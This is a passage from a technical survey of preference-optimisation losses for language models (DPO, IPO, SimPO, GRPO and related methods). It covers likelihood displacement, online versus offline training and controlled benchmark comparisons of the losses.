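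The proposed remedy is to remove pairs whose responses are too similar. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again beyond that, so the remedy discards at least 85% of the data. Training on a separate set of human-labelled responses from many different models also avoided displacement. Developers can discard less data by collecting more distinct responses in the first place.

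Displacement is probably less harmful in ordinary instruction-following, where many different responses are acceptable, than in mathematics, where few responses are correct and nearly any displacement favours wrong ones.

### What later work found

The probability of the chosen response often rises before it falls, so a short training run can end before the fall begins. *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao et al., 2024) reports this pattern in a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in the training pairs. The chosen responses gained probability at first, but later lost it to the two unseen ones. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports the same rise and fall for DPO, as does *ACPO* (2026) for models that process images and text.

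Yan and colleagues explain the fall by comparing the loss's derivatives with respect to the two probabilities. The derivative for the rejected response is larger by a factor of π(y⁺)/π(y⁻), which is 2 for the reference policy in the example above and 10 for the displaced one. They conclude that DPO gradually turns into suppression of the rejected response. But the derivatives with respect to log probabilities are always equal and opposite, so this calculation alone can't explain why the chosen response becomes less likely.

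Some drops in a response's probability are corrections. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO raises a response's probability when its true chance of winning exceeds the chance implied by the policy. If the policy implies that a response wins 90% of its comparisons and it wins only 80%, lowering its probability is right.

*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) gives a more fundamental explanation, based on the KL penalty. It splits DPO's population loss into two parts. The first raises or lowers each response's probability according to its win rate, and the second keeps the policy close to the reference policy without using preference labels. In practice, DPO computes both parts only on the rated pairs, where the second part depends only on the difference between the two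 responses.

Guo and colleagues prove that computing the second part over all responses would determine the absolute probabilities. At the optimum, if one exists, the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) is the same for every unrated response, higher for responses that win more than half of their comparisons, and lower for those that win less than half. The displaced policy in the example violates this rule because its ratio is lower for the chosen response (0.5) than for the unrated ones (1.27). The improved policy's ratios are in the required order, with 2.5 for the chosen response, 0.64 for the unrated ones and 0.5 for the rejected one.

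Summing over every possible response is impossible, so PRO treats all the unrated responses as one large response, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the rated responses. In the paper's experiments, PRO reduced the problem and performed as well as DPO or better.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* proves that the DPO loss also corresponds to a version of the RLHF objective whose KL penalty covers only the rated responses. For each rated response, the penalty contains the term u log u, where u = π(y)/π_ref(y). This term is lowest at u = 1/e, about 0.37, and probability can move to unrated responses without penalty. If an unrated response has a reward at least as high as the rated ones, the best policy gives each rated response at most 37% of its reference probability. The chosen response in the example would get at most 0.074.

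The proof concerns optimal policies, so it doesn't show that training will reach one of this kind. It is still a reason to choose a penalty whose minimum is at u = 1 or higher. SquaredPO's penalty, ½(log u)², meets this condition, but χPO's doesn't, because its minimum is at about u = 0.57. The condition is necessary for preventing displacement, but the paper doesn't show that it is sufficient.

SquaredPO reduced displacement without eliminating it. Among chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass through the data, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three passes under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. After four passes, DPO's win rate against the starting model had fallen from 51.8% to 34.7%, while SquaredPO's had barely changed, from 50.8% to 51.0%. After a single pass, the usual amount of DPO training, DPO was slightly ahead, but the difference was within the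 noise. The experiment used DPO's standard settings for both losses, which may have worsened SquaredPO's results.

### Suan and over-refusal

In September 2026, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, argued that displacement is a safety weakness shared by most direct alignment methods, because most of them have the general form that Razin and colleagues analysed. They link it to poorer responses and over-refusal, in which a model rejects harmless requests. Their alternative, Suan, has the loss

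−log σ(log π(y⁺) − log π(y⁻) + τ) + β · [log cosh(s(y⁺)/2) + log cosh(s(y⁻)/2)]

The first term compares the two responses without a reference policy. The constant τ reduces the weight on pairs the model already ranks correctly. The second term is zero when both responses have their reference probabilities and grows as either probability moves away from its reference value. Its gradient levels off at large distances, unlike that of a squared penalty, so the term can't dominate training.

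Cherednichenko and Klypa fine-tuned eight base models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on general instructions and then trained them on safety preferences. They compared Suan with DPO, IPO and SafeDPO, a DPO variant that also uses labels marking each response as safe or unsafe. The table averages their results over the eight models. HarmBench measures how often harmful prompts succeed, OR-Bench measures refusals of harmless prompts, and a judge model scored from 1 to 5 how helpful the responses to AlpacaEval prompts were.

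| Training | Successful attacks (HarmBench) | Over-refusal (OR-Bench) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.6% | 1.9% | 4.3 |
| DPO | 4.8% | 31.7% | 3.9 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1% | 20.6% | 3.2 |
| IPO | 26.3% | 4.0% | 4.3 |
| Suan | 11.6% | 4.0% | 4.4 |

Suan blocked most of the attacks that worked on the SFT models and added little over-refusal. DPO blocked more attacks, but it also rejected nearly a third of the harmless prompts. Cherednichenko and Klypa tracked the likelihood of the chosen responses during Gemma-2's training. It fell markedly under DPO and SafeDPO but not under Suan.

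IPO has the same general form as DPO but hardly over-refused, so that form alone isn't enough to cause over-refusal. IPO may have changed the models less, which would also explain its weaker protection against attacks. Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned Suan's settings but used the defaults for the three existing methods, and the same β can give DPO and IPO very different step sizes.

The failure is also in the opposite direction from the one in the earlier experiment. DPO made models refuse too little when Razin and colleagues trained them mostly on pairs of refusals, and too much when Cherednichenko and Klypa trained them on pairs from a safety dataset. Displacement means that probability moves away from the chosen responses, but where it goes depends on the model and the data.

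### Which design changes help?

To prevent displacement, a design change must make the loss depend on something besides the difference between the two log probabilities. The table compares several losses on the displaced and improved policies from the first example, with β = 1 for all except Suan.

| Loss | Displaced policy (0.10 and 0.01) | Improved policy (0.50 and 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.182 | 0.182 |
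| IPO | 1.231 | 1.231 |
| DPO without the reference policy | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| DPO with an SFT term, λ = 0.1 | 0.413 | 0.252 |
| SimPO with γ = 0; chosen response 2 tokens, rejected 4 | 0.693 | 0.512 |
| SimPO with γ = 0; chosen response 4 tokens, rejected 2 | 0.164 | 0.236 |
| Suan, τ = 1 and β = 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.052 |

Adding an SFT term, −λ log π(y⁺), to the loss should make the chosen response's probability fall less, or rise. Razin and colleagues prove that this term always pushes the response's log probability up, at a rate of λ times the squared norm of the log probability's gradient. In their refusal experiment, adding the term to DPO prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the data raised refusal rates more.

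The effect of such a term depends on whether it is inside or outside σ. DPO-Positive (DPOP) puts a penalty inside σ that applies only when the chosen response falls below its reference probability. The policy can offset this penalty by making the rejected response even less likely, which may be why *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that DPOP shares DPO's problem. An SFT term outside σ is harder to offset because widening the margin can lower the DPO loss only by a limited amount, at most another 0.182 in the example.

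A loss can keep the chosen response likely without improving the model. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss at several settings. They used a reward model to compare the trained models' responses with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo. Models that gave the chosen responses a higher likelihood did not reliably win more often, and a curve fitted the relationship with about 25% less error than a straight line. Higher likelihood was associated with better recall of facts, but output was more varied and performance on new prompts was better when likelihood was slightly lower.

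Shi and colleagues suggest watching for two signs that likelihood has fallen too far. One is that the ten most likely next tokens lose total probability, which makes the output more random. The other is that entropy among those ten tokens starts to fall, meaning that they share their probability less evenly. This can mean that tokens outside the chosen response are replacing its tokens as the most likely. Developers can use these signs to decide when to stop training or strengthen the SFT term.

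The best direction also depends on the data. If the model already writes better responses than the dataset's chosen ones, an SFT term would train it to write worse ones. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) therefore proposes a family of losses that let developers control separately whether the chosen and rejected responses become more or less likely. Asadi and colleagues instead add a penalty for changing the sum of the two log probabilities. If that sum stayed fixed, the probabilities in the example would end at 0.45 for the chosen response and 0.045 for the rejected one. They report that training with this penalty scores better than DPO on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation.

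SimPO averages log probability over tokens, so each unit of log probability counts for more in the shorter response. By Razin and colleagues' analysis, this length normalisation should protect the chosen response when it is shorter than the rejected one and make it more vulnerable when it is longer. The two SimPO rows in the table show both cases. When the chosen response is longer, the displaced policy has the lower loss. If both responses have the same length, normalisation doesn't help separate the two policies.

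The protection may still help where displacement is worst. Razin and colleagues found that in pairs with high CHES scores, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one, and SimPO gives the chosen response more weight in such cases. Their experiments used DPO and IPO, so they did not test this prediction. Zhao and colleagues' RainbowPO experiment isolated length normalisation, but the gain in win rate could come from reduced displacement or from better control of response length.

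Removing the reference policy from the margin shifts the loss curve by a constant for each pair. This changes how much weight a pair has and when training on it slows down, but not the direction of its update. The loss constrains absolute probabilities no more than before, so this change alone should not prevent displacement.

There is little direct evidence on this point. Suan has no reference policy in its comparison term and showed little displacement, but its second term does use the reference policy, so its results can't show what happens when a developer only removes it. Meng and colleagues report that SimPO stayed close to its starting point, but small learning rates may explain that.

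### A defect shared by a family of losses

A proof about a whole family of losses can show a defect that every member shares. These losses don't determine the absolute probabilities because they depend only on the difference between two log probabilities, and changing the curve from logistic to squared doesn't alter that. IPO's finite target margin helps when raters are unanimous, but Razin and colleagues also found displacement when they repeated their one-word and CHES experiments with IPO.

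Losses in the family can still cause different amounts of displacement, because they weight pairs differently and stop at different margins. Switching from DPO to IPO might therefore reduce displacement in a particular training run, but removing its cause requires adding a term that depends on absolute probabilities or collecting data that constrain them.

Readers can check whether a new loss has the same defect by adding the same constant to both responses' log probabilities. If the loss never changes, it doesn't determine the absolute probabilities, whatever its shape. KTO and ORPO do change under this test, so the general proof doesn't cover them, and Razin and colleagues left open whether displacement also occurs with them. Passing the test doesn't guarantee better results, as SimPO's case with a longer chosen response shows.

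## Is training on stored preference pairs equivalent to reinforcement learning?

DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy, yet training on fresh samples from the model often gives better results than training on stored pairs. Limited data doesn't seem to explain this gap. The proofs covered so far concern only the optimum, but *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves an equivalence that holds for any dataset, however small.

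If the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of scores, where a policy scores a response by its log probability, then fitting either one to the preference pairs is the same classification problem with the same solution. Reinforcement learning then converts the reward model's scores into a policy. If it does so exactly, it produces the same policy as training directly on the pairs. This result assumes no reference policy, but a second theorem extends it to training with one, provided the model can represent the best policies exactly.

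Fresh samples don't obviously help either. The reward model that labels them was trained on the same stored pairs, so its labels add no new information about what people prefer.

### One loss, two sources of data

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), who developed GPO, trained 770-million-parameter policies with the same loss, IPO, on both offline and online data. The offline runs used a fixed dataset, while the online runs sampled two responses from the current policy and labelled them with a preference model trained on that dataset. An 11-billion-parameter model, rather than human raters, labelled the original data and judged the results.

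The tasks were summarisation, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. At the same KL divergence from the starting policy, models trained online generally won more comparisons than models trained offline, and their peak performance was higher on all four tasks. Poor tuning of the offline runs is unlikely to explain the gap, because Tang and colleagues tried several settings for those runs and only one for the online runs.

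One possible cause is that stored pairs cover too few responses. A response missing from the pairs can become more likely without changing DPO's loss, whereas RLHF's KL penalty applies to whatever the policy generates. If the probability of such a response rises from 1% to 99%, the penalty is about 0.45 units of reward at β = 0.1. Swamy and colleagues credit Song and colleagues (2024) with proving that DPO and IPO need better coverage than online RLHF for this reason.

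Missing regularisation can't be the whole explanation, though. Swamy and colleagues report that adding the KL penalty to DPO doesn't fully close the gap with online training, which still did better in their experiments when both versions used the same regulariser.

Tang and colleagues tested coverage more directly by saving every pair from an online run and reusing them as an offline dataset. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run step for step, apart from small hardware differences. Training on the same pairs fully shuffled was hardly better than training on the original offline dataset, except on Chatbot Arena, even though shuffling doesn't change which responses are covered. Light shuffling did no harm. So for most tasks, it mattered whether the pairs resembled what the policy was likely to write at that point in training.

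Better responses did not close the gap between offline and online training. When Tang and colleagues generated both responses in each pair with the final online policy, offline training improved only slightly on the starting policy. Pairs with at least one response from the starting policy worked better than pairs from two later policies. A dataset of excellent responses can therefore still be unsuitable for a particular model.

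Better ranking did not lead to better responses either. Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the stored pairs correctly, while online policies stayed slightly below 50% but wrote better responses. Among the offline runs, ranking accuracy had little correlation with win rate.

Tang and colleagues also trained policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. The gap between online and ordinary offline training shrank slowly as the policy grew. On two of three tasks, offline training on the shuffled online data came much closer to matching online training at larger sizes, so coverage may explain more of the gap for larger models. All of these models are small by current standards. Collecting the shuffled dataset also requires running online training first.

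### Judging may be easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues reproduced the gap using DPO for both online and offline training. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. For the online version, they sampled 25 responses to each prompt from the starting policy, ranked them with a reward model, and trained on the best and worst. The reward model started from the same checkpoint as the offline policy and was trained on the same preference data, but had one extra layer. With GPT-4o as the judge, online training led by 10 to 12 percentage points across several dataset sizes.

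Their explanation is that judging a response can be easier than writing a good one. For example, a model can judge a route through a maze by checking whether the route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to find such a route it has to choose the right turn at every junction.

Generating a response one token at a time creates the same difficulty. Suppose a response can start with token a or b, and each has two possible endings. The rewards are 2 and 0 for the responses starting with a, and 1.5 for both responses starting with b. With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives all four responses equal probability, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to exp(reward), so it starts with b 52% of the time, although the single best response starts with a. To choose the first token correctly, the policy has to account for every ending, whereas a reward model can score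 each finished response separately.

RLHF first finds a simple reward function and then searches for a policy that is optimal for it. Offline training searches among all policies, including those that are optimal only for complicated rewards. Swamy and colleagues prove that if the second stage of RLHF is exact, the result is the policy that best fits the data among those optimal for some simple reward. This is consistent with their equivalence theorem, which assumes that both methods search the same set of policies, because a preference for simple reward functions restricts RLHF to a smaller set.

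They also tested rival explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training hardly changed the win rate, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples merely make optimisation easier. A much smaller reward model selected summaries about as well as one the size of the policy, as we would expect if good summaries are easy to recognise.

Their account predicts no gap when judging is as hard as writing, and they tested this prediction on summaries. When they limited summaries to two words, online training added at most about one percentage point. When they scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a particular human-written summary, online training added nothing. A reward model would need the human summary to predict that score, and a model that had the summary could output it.

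Both results have other explanations. Stored pairs cover the possible two-word summaries much better than the possible longer ones, so the coverage account also predicts a smaller gap there. And a reward model that has to infer an unseen summary may produce labels too poor to improve any policy.

Swamy and colleagues found that separate reward models predicted held-out preferences more accurately than policies used as reward models, and attributed this to the difficulty of learning to write. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) challenges this part of the argument by proving that a policy can learn to judge through its implicit rewards without learning to write. In its experiment, models learned to recognise Hamiltonian cycles (routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start) but couldn't generate them.

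This is possible because implicit rewards depend on relative changes in probability. A correct response can become a thousand times more likely and still almost never appear. The difference in accuracy therefore needs another explanation, but the result is consistent with Tang and colleagues' finding that a policy can rank stored pairs well and still generate poor responses.

### GRPO as a comparison of right and wrong answers

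Since GRPO became popular for training models on mathematics and code, several papers have argued that it is a form of DPO. In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) consider right-or-wrong rewards, as when a program checks the final answer to a maths problem. Suppose GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt, and a share q of them are right and get reward 1, while the rest get reward 0. Let g(y) be the gradient of log π(y|x), the direction that makes response y more likely.

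1. The group's average reward is q, and its standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)). GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Right responses get (1 − q) / √(q(1 − q)), and wrong ones get −q / √(q(1 − q)).
2. GRPO multiplies each g(y) by this number and averages over the group. Right responses make up a share q of the group, so their total contribution is √(q(1 − q)) times their average gradient. Wrong responses contribute the same multiple of their own average gradient, with a minus sign.
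3. The whole update is therefore √(q(1 − q)) · (average g of right responses − average g of wrong responses).

The difference between two averages equals the average difference over all right–wrong pairs. We can therefore compare the contribution of each pair with DPO's:

GRPO: √(q(1 − q)) · (g(y⁺) − g(y⁻))

DPO: βσ(−βρ) · (g(y⁺) − g(y⁻))

Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026) state this result as a theorem in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*. For a single pair, GRPO and DPO update the model in the same direction but weight the update differently. GRPO's weight is 0.5 when half the responses are right, 0.24 when one in 16 is right, and zero when all are right or all are wrong. DPO's weight shrinks as the margin between the preferred and rejected responses grows.

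Two losses that share a direction for each pair are equivalent only in a weak sense, as the earlier comparison of DPO and IPO showed. Wu and colleagues classify both methods as "contrastive", but their definition allows each loss its own coefficient for every token, so it covers a very large class of losses.

GRPO's variants change the weights. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* explains that Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, which makes the weight q(1 − q), and that DAPO discards groups whose responses are all right or all wrong.

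### What the derivation leaves out

The derivation above simplifies GRPO in several ways.

- **Clipping.** GRPO limits how far each token's probability can move from its value when the model generated the response. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) ignores clipping by assuming that the probability ratio stays at 1, which is true at the first update on each batch. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) keeps the clipping and still obtains a difference between right and wrong responses, but in terms of clipped probability ratios.
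- **The reference policy.** The full GRPO objective, as *EFRame* (2025) gives it, subtracts a KL penalty. Wu and colleagues omit this penalty because they regard it as mainly a regulariser. But it changes the optimum. Without the penalty, any policy that always answers correctly is optimal, however far it is from the reference policy.
- **Length.** The original GRPO divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens, which standard DPO doesn't do.
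- **Graded rewards.** If responses can earn partial credit, they no longer form two groups with equal rewards. Gaikwad's counterexample to rewriting GRPO as a pairwise loss used graded rewards, so it doesn't conflict with this derivation.

The most important omission is that GRPO's samples change as the policy learns. Let p be the policy's current probability of answering correctly, and let G⁺ and G⁻ be the average gradients over all its right and wrong responses. Probabilities always add up to one, so the average of g over everything the policy might write is zero:

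p · G⁺ + (1 − p) · G⁻ = 0

From this it follows that

p(1 − p) · (G⁺ − G⁻) = p · G⁺

The right-hand side is the gradient of p. With fresh samples, the difference between right and wrong responses therefore points, on average, in the direction that raises the probability of a correct answer fastest. Subtracting the wrong responses doesn't change this direction, but Wu and colleagues show that it can make the update less noisy if the gradients of right and wrong responses are positively correlated.

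Stored pairs have no such guarantee, because the average of g over stored responses generally isn't zero. The same formula can then lower the probability of correct answers, as it did in the displacement experiments. So GRPO and DPO can apply the same update to a given pair but differ in whether their pairs prevent this drop.

The boundary isn't absolute, since GRPO can also train on somewhat outdated samples. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao et al.) reinterprets a simple relative of GRPO as an off-policy algorithm. It recommends limiting the size of updates and actively choosing the data distribution when samples no longer come from the current policy.

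### Two responses instead of sixteen

If GRPO works by comparing right and wrong responses, a group of two should be enough. Wu and colleagues trained three models on maths problems with groups of 2 and 16 responses, making ten passes through the prompts each time. The table shows accuracy averaged over five benchmarks, with 32 attempts per problem. DAPO here refers to a set of maths problems.

| Model and training problems | Before training | 2 responses | 16 responses | Training hours, 2 vs 16 |
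|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 18.1% | 33.4% | 34.3% | 2.1 vs 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 21.3% | 40.4% | 39.9% | 2.4 vs 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH | 33.3% | 42.2% | 43.8% | 7.1 vs 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DAPO | 18.1% | 33.9% | 35.9% | 2.1 vs 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 21.3% | 41.7% | 42.9% | 3.6 vs 17.7 |

Wu and colleagues report that training with groups of two responses retained 98.1% of the performance of groups of 16, with 12.5% of the generated responses and 21% of the training time. The 98.1% includes what the models could do before training. Groups of two achieved about 94% of the improvement in accuracy that groups of 16 did, which is still a good result for an eighth of the responses.

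The runs differed in more than group size. Wu and colleagues used 256 prompts per batch for groups of two and 32 for groups of 16, to keep 512 responses in each batch. They also raised the learning rate eightfold for groups of two, because those runs made fewer updates.

Group size also changes how much each prompt counts. With two responses, the average update is the gradient of p. With a very large group, it is that gradient divided by √(p(1 − p)), which multiplies it by 2 when p is 50% and by about 10 when p is 1%. Large groups therefore put relatively more weight on very hard and very easy problems. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the scaling factor and leave open whether it helps.

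Another difficulty is that two attempts at a hard problem often both fail and teach the model nothing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends larger groups when fewer than 10% of attempts succeed. Wu and colleagues prove that small groups are at least as likely as large ones to find a correct answer if the total number of attempts is equal and the model doesn't get worse. But their main experiment gave the small groups only an eighth as many attempts.

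The experiment is good evidence that GRPO doesn't need large groups. It can't show that GRPO is equivalent to offline DPO, because both versions were online and neither used DPO's loss.

### Online IPO as a game

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a stronger equivalence, which connects online IPO with a game between two policies that answer the same prompt. Each policy's payoff is its win rate minus β times its KL divergence from the reference policy, plus β times the other policy's divergence. At a Nash equilibrium, neither policy can increase its payoff by changing only its own behaviour.

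IPO's offline optimum has the form

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp((win rate of y against responses from μ) / β)

where μ is the fixed distribution that produced the data. Online IPO draws both responses from the current policy, so π replaces μ and appears on both sides of the equation. A policy that satisfies it is the best answer to itself, which makes it the game's Nash equilibrium. Calandriello and colleagues also prove that, up to a constant factor, online IPO has the same average gradient as self-play, in which a policy improves by competing against a copy of itself.

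Changing the source of the responses can change which response the policy favours. In the earlier three-group example, a majority prefers A to B, but B beats C more often than A does. With an even reference policy, β = 0.1 and equal sampling, offline IPO gives B 71% and A 26%. With the same raters, loss and β, online IPO gives A 54% and B 41%. As the online policy stops producing C, B's wins over C count for less, and the majority's preference for A over B counts for more.

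The result doesn't extend to DPO in general. With only two possible responses, online DPO and online IPO have different optima unless raters are evenly split, just like the offline versions. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the RLHF solution remains a stationary point of online DPO, where the average update is zero. When that model fails, DPO is harder to analyse because its optimum generally has no explicit formula, as *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* notes.

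Calandriello and colleagues compared online versions of several losses on summarisation, with a 770-million-parameter policy and PaLM 2 as the judge. Online IPO won 61% of comparisons against both online DPO and online SLiC, and 79% against a basic reinforcement learning method. The 79% figure probably overstates IPO's advantage, because they chose IPO's best checkpoint by its performance against a fixed reinforcement learning checkpoint. The comparison still shows that the choice of loss can matter when every method trains on fresh samples.

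### Separating the loss from the data

The experiments that change only the data show that fresh samples have an effect of their own, but its size depends on the loss. With IPO, offline training on shuffled pairs had mostly fallen short of online training. When Tang and colleagues repeated the test with a loss that only imitates the better response in each pair, offline training roughly matched online training. Imitation apparently needs good coverage, while a loss that also lowers the probability of some responses needs pairs that match the policy as it changes.

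Stored data can also be close enough to the policy's own output at the start of training. In one of Swamy and colleagues' experiments, the starting policy generated all the stored summaries and GPT-4o labelled them. Offline DPO did about as well as online DPO from the same starting policy. But sampling new summaries from the resulting DPO policy, and labelling them with a reward model trained on the same data, improved the results further. In this case, the advantage of online training came from updating the samples after the policy had changed.

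*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which generates responses, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them. Both methods used the same prompts and answer checker on a synthetic counting task. GRPO scored 10.9 percentage points higher, and three rounds of fresh sampling for rejection-sampling fine-tuning closed 3.2 points of that gap. The rest could come from the loss, since only GRPO learns from wrong answers, or from GRPO's more frequent sampling.

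Truong and colleagues provide evidence that loss design matters even with fresh data. Their method samples four attempts from the current policy and pairs the best with the worst. With only DPO's loss on whole attempts, it scored 8 to 16 points below a GRPO variant on four benchmarks. Adding preferences between individual steps raised its scores close to or above the variant's, and giving more weight to difficult pairs put it ahead on all four. Their theorem about shared directions does not predict these differences.

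The loss determines how strongly each pair counts, when training on it slows down, and whether individual probabilities matter or only their ratio. The data source determines which responses training compares and whether training can correct a policy that has drifted towards responses missing from the original pairs. Developers can change the loss and the data source separately. DPO becomes an online method if they keep replacing its pairs with fresh samples, and GRPO loses much of its benefit if they keep training on old samples.

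## What do controlled comparisons of losses find?

To find out what a loss contributes, researchers can train the same starting model on the same data with many losses. Three recent studies did this: *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) and *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026). DPO did well in all three. SimPO did well in one and came last in part of another.

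Much of that disagreement comes from how the researchers chose β and the learning rate. Li used the same values for every loss (equal settings), while the other two studies tuned them separately for each loss on a similar budget (equal tuning).

| Study | Models | Training tasks | Methods | Settings | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama, Mistral and Qwen, 3 to 14 billion parameters | Summaries, chat, maths | 8 offline losses | Usually six or more values of β and up to four learning rates per loss | Judge models; correct answers in maths |
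| Li | Qwen, 0.5 to 7 billion parameters | Grade-school maths | DPO and 19 variants at 1.5 billion parameters; fewer at other sizes | β = 0.1 and one learning rate | Correct answers |
| Spangher and colleagues | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Summaries, dialogue | 17 algorithms, about half of them reinforcement learning | Three values of each of three settings | A judge model with 7 billion parameters |

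### Eight losses in one pipeline

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared four pairwise losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) with four pointwise ones. In the formulas below, p(y) is again the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities.

| Pointwise loss | Formula |
|---|---|
| ASFT (Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning) | −log p(y⁺) − log(1 − p(y⁻)) |
| APO-Zero (Anchored Preference Optimization) | σ(βs(y⁻)) − σ(βs(y⁺)) |
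| NCA (Noise Contrastive Alignment) | −log σ(βs(y⁺)) − ½ log σ(−βs(y⁺)) − ½ log σ(−βs(y⁻)) |
| Cal-DPO (Calibrated DPO) | −log σ(ρ) + (s(y⁺) − 1/(2β))² + (s(y⁻) + 1/(2β))² |

The grouping is slightly loose, because Cal-DPO's first term is pairwise. The study also leaves out KTO, the best-known pointwise loss.

ORPO and ASFT originally combine imitation (SFT) and preference training in one stage and have no β, so both needed two changes to fit the pipeline. Gorbatovski and colleagues moved SFT into a separate stage and kept only the preference term in the loss. On Llama 3.1 8B, this raised ORPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, about level with DPO's 23.4%. ASFT rose from 14.5% to 16.4%. Keeping an SFT term in the loss can protect the chosen response from displacement, but when combined with the separate SFT stage, it gave only 13.4% for ORPO and 11.4% for ASFT.

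The second change was to multiply the log odds by β, so that β = 1 gives the original preference term. Tuning β instead of leaving it at 1 raised ORPO's win rate by 7.0 points on Reddit summaries and 3.5 points on AlpacaEval 2, and ASFT's by 43.4 and 8.3 points. Without β, ASFT would have looked like a very poor loss for summarisation, mainly because it lacked a setting that other losses have.

With every loss tuned, the summarisation results were nearly tied. GPT-4o compared summaries from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the dataset's reference summaries for 500 posts. The model's summaries won between 90.2% and 92.6% of comparisons with seven of the eight losses, and 87.2% with ASFT. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the differences among the top seven are too small to rank them reliably.

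### Pairwise losses against pointwise losses

Gorbatovski and colleagues found larger differences when they trained chat models on UltraFeedback. The table gives each loss's best result. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult user requests, and the maths column averages six benchmarks.

| Loss | Type | Llama 3B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen 14B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
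| DPO | Pairwise | 11.4% | 26.8% | 19.0% | 32.8% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.2% | 28.2% | 19.1% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.6% | 27.7% | 21.5% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.7% | 28.3% | 20.9% | 32.8% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.4% | 23.2% | 17.3% | 30.8% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.3% | 23.2% | 15.1% | 30.8% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.6% | 23.2% | 15.2% | 31.0% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.6% | 20.8% | 13.5% | 30.8% |

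On Llama 8B, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one, by an average of 5.1 points on AlpacaEval 2. The same split appeared on Mistral 7B. The four pairwise losses had much closer scores on AlpacaEval 2, which fits Tang and colleagues' finding that the GPO curves have similar peaks.

A permutation test checks whether such a split could be a coincidence. There are 70 ways to divide eight losses into two groups of four. If the type of loss made no difference, the pairwise–pointwise division would have the largest gap in its favour with probability 1/70, or 0.014. On Llama 8B, it had the largest gap on all four measures, so each p-value was 0.014, the lowest the test can give with 70 divisions. The results for the 3B model were mixed, with p-values from 0.014 to 0.44.

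The test treats the eight losses as the sample, so it doesn't account for how much results vary between training runs with the same loss. The four measures also come from the same trained models, so they aren't four independent confirmations.

Comparisons that change only the type of loss are more informative. ORPO and ASFT both use log odds, but ORPO, which is pairwise, scored 28.3% on AlpacaEval 2, while ASFT, which is pointwise, scored 20.8%. Gorbatovski and colleagues also built pairwise and pointwise versions of two other scores and tested them on maths with Qwen 14B. With AlphaPO's score, which applies a power transformation to a response's average token probability, the pairwise version reached 31.6% and the pointwise version 29.2%. With f-DPO's forward-KL score, the pairwise version reached 28.4% and the pointwise version 27.5%.

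The last pair of results also weakens the paper's conclusion that the choice of score is secondary. The pairwise forward-KL loss did worse than all four pointwise losses in the table. It trailed DPO by 4.4 points, about three times the average gap between the pairwise and pointwise losses on the same benchmarks. The conclusion therefore holds for log ratios and log odds, but not for every score. Losses of the same type can also perform differently. On Mistral 7B, SimPO scored 22.3% on Arena-Hard and IPO 15.9%, and their confidence intervals don't overlap.

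Each AlpacaEval 2 figure is the best of many runs, chosen by its score on AlpacaEval 2 itself. Choosing runs this way favours losses whose results vary widely from run to run. Averaging each loss's three best runs on Llama 8B moves ORPO from first among the pairwise losses to last, at 25.7%. The best pointwise loss, Cal-DPO, averages 22.8%, so the pairwise losses still score higher than the pointwise ones.

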